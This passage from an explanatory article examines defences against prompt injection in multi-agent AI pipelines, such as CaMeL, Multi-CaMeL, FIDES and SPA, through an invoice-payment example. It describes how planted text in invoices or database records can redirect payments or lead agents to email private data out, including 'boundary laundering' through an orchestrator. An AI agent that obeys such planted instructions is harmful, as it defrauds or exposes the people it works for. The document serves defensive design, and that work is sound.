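If the main model needs to know something about untrusted text, it can ask a second model that has no tools. The software can restrict the answer to yes or no, which is one bit, or to a short list of options, which is three bits if there are eight. That leaves almost no room for an instruction, so a company may decide to treat such answers as trusted. This means lowering their label, a decision that always comes from outside the label system, which has no way to check whether it is justified.

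But one bit can be enough for a fraudster. If the second model has to say whether an invoice looks genuine, a persuasive note might produce a false "yes". In the invoice company, an ordinary program would be a safer trusted step. It could compare the account number on the invoice with the one in the supplier's record and, if they matched, give the Payer the number from the record. The invoice could then influence whether the company paid, but not where the money went. A supplier that really had changed banks would have to wait for staff to confirm the new account.

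With its label checks on, FIDES completed 52.5% of banking tasks, more than the ordinary agent with checks but far fewer than the same agent without them. AgentDojo counted only three attacks as successful, and the researchers judged those harmless or blocked. These tests didn't restrict the second model's answers, so they don't show how much doing so would help.

FIDES doesn't prevent every leak. Private data can still influence which tools an agent calls and in what order, and an observer might learn something about the data from those calls. Labels also have to be stored with the data. If the Matcher's notes go into a folder without their labels, the Payer will read them as ordinary company records. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) therefore proposes labeling everything that agents write to memory, retrieve from it or receive from a tool,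 and adding a check before each transfer.

### Plans made before anyone reads the invoice

A company can also decide which steps will run before any agent reads outside text. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, asks one model to write a short program based only on the user's request. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material. For the invoice company, the program might be:

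1. fields = read(invoice)
2. order = match(fields)
3. if check(fields, order) approves: pay(order)

A note on the invoice can change the contents of "fields" and therefore whether the check succeeds, but it can't add a fourth step or remove the check. CaMeL also records where each value came from and can apply rules to it before a tool runs. This is necessary because a fraudster doesn't have to change the plan if it already pays whatever account is on the invoice. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and that features inherited from Python make it hard to prove strong guarantees about the plans.

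#### When safe agents form an unsafe system

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* tested whether several agents are safe if each uses CaMeL. In the main example, an orchestrator asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted request to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents followed their plans correctly, but the orchestrator put the summary inside its instruction to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole instruction as a trusted request, wrote a plan based on it, and emailed the data to the outsider.

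The researchers call this boundary laundering and prove that it can happen in almost any hierarchy of this kind with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data. The proof assumes that an agent can use a tool's result in its next instruction, as most orchestrators do.

Their solution, Multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into two parts. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction, while any data from tools goes into variables the model can't read. The software blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the invoice pipeline, the orchestrator could tell the Payer to "pay the approved order" and attach the details as a variable, but it couldn't add the Reader's remark about new bank details to the instruction.

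The researchers ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without protection, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with Multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, even without protection, but they warn that stronger attacks might have.

The guarantee covers only hierarchies in which every agent has one parent and agents communicate only by calling each other. The researchers leave shared memory for future work, so Multi-CaMeL wouldn't make the invoice company's original folder safe. The current software can also miss indirect influence, for example when untrusted data determines which of two trusted values a variable receives.

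#### Plans and labels across several days

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) combines a fixed plan with labels that persist across requests. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice that contains a fraudster's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks it to pay the invoice. SPA writes a complete plan for each request before running any tool. While planning Tuesday's payment, the model receives a description of the saved item but not its contents. The software retrieves the account number with its original "untrusted" label and can refuse to use it for a payment.

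In tests with several requests, hiding the saved values from the planning model lowered task completion only slightly, from 65.9% to 62.5%. Adding the label rules lowered it much further, to 35.3%. In tests with single requests, the software rejected about 53% of all runs, usually because the plan used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data. The invoice company would have the same problem if it took the amount from the invoice, but it could use the amount from its own purchase order instead.

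### What the protection costs

| Comparison | Successful attacks | Completed tasks without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent → FIDES with checks (GPT-4o) | 152 → 0 | 84% → 50%, average of four areas |
| Ordinary agents → CaMeL in each agent (five models) | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points fewer |
| Ordinary agents → Multi-CaMeL (five models) | 12.9% → 0.0% | 24.8 points fewer |
| SPA's fixed plan → the same with labels, single requests | 0.4% → 0.0% | 53.0% → 29.0% |
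| SPA's fixed plan → the same with labels, several requests | 0.3% → 0.2% | 62.5% → 35.3% |

The rows come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The task figures for the two versions of CaMeL come from a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Labels may still be worth using in SPA, even though they prevented only four of 949 attacks in the single-request tests, because all four were in banking, where one mistake can do more harm than many unfinished tasks. The 0.2% in the last row represents two runs, and the label check had rejected the plans in both.

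Better models reduce the loss in task completion. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 13.4 points with the two strongest models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one further point. Many of the failures happened because an agent couldn't change its plan after seeing a result. The invoice pipeline rarely needs to change its plan, because its steps are the same for almost every invoice, so a fixed plan would probably reduce its task completion less than it did for the general assistants in these tests.

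Delays are a smaller problem. In MemClaw, a typical write took 1.8 seconds and a typical search 0.7 seconds. Margalit and colleagues didn't compare this with a store without access rules, so it isn't clear how much time the rules add. A few seconds per invoice hardly matter for a company that processes 500 invoices a day, but delays could matter for agents that read and write hundreds of times during one task.

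### A decision for each path

For each path that the audit finds, starting with those that let outside text reach an agent with the power to act, the company can decide as follows:

1. If the receiving agent needs nothing from the path, remove it.
2. If it needs only certain facts, narrow the path to those facts. Allow one writer, give the facts a fixed format, and take them from a trusted source where possible.
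3. If it needs the full text, draw the path in the diagram as an arrow. The path then gets the same reviews, logs, access rules and marker tests as any other connection.

For the invoice company, this gives:

| Path | What the receiving agent needs | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Match notes, from Matcher to Payer | The payment reference | Remove it, and send the reference through the Checker |
| Shared limit on supplier lookups | Nothing from other agents | Remove it by giving each agent its own limit, and stop the payment if a lookup fails |
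| CrewAI's memory, if the company wants it back | Suppliers' usual order number formats | Narrow it to a store for the Matchers, with no access for the Payer |
| Intake folder, from Reader to Matcher | The invoice text | Draw it, and label the text as untrusted |
| Approval record, from Checker to Payer | The verdict, amount, account and reference | Draw it, with the Checker as the only writer |

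Adding a path to the diagram documents it but doesn't make it safe. If the Payer needed the full match notes, an arrow from the Matcher to the Payer would make the diagram accurate, but it would also show that the company was breaking its own rule. The company would have to send the notes through the Checker, or have someone responsible for payments change the rule and accept the risk.
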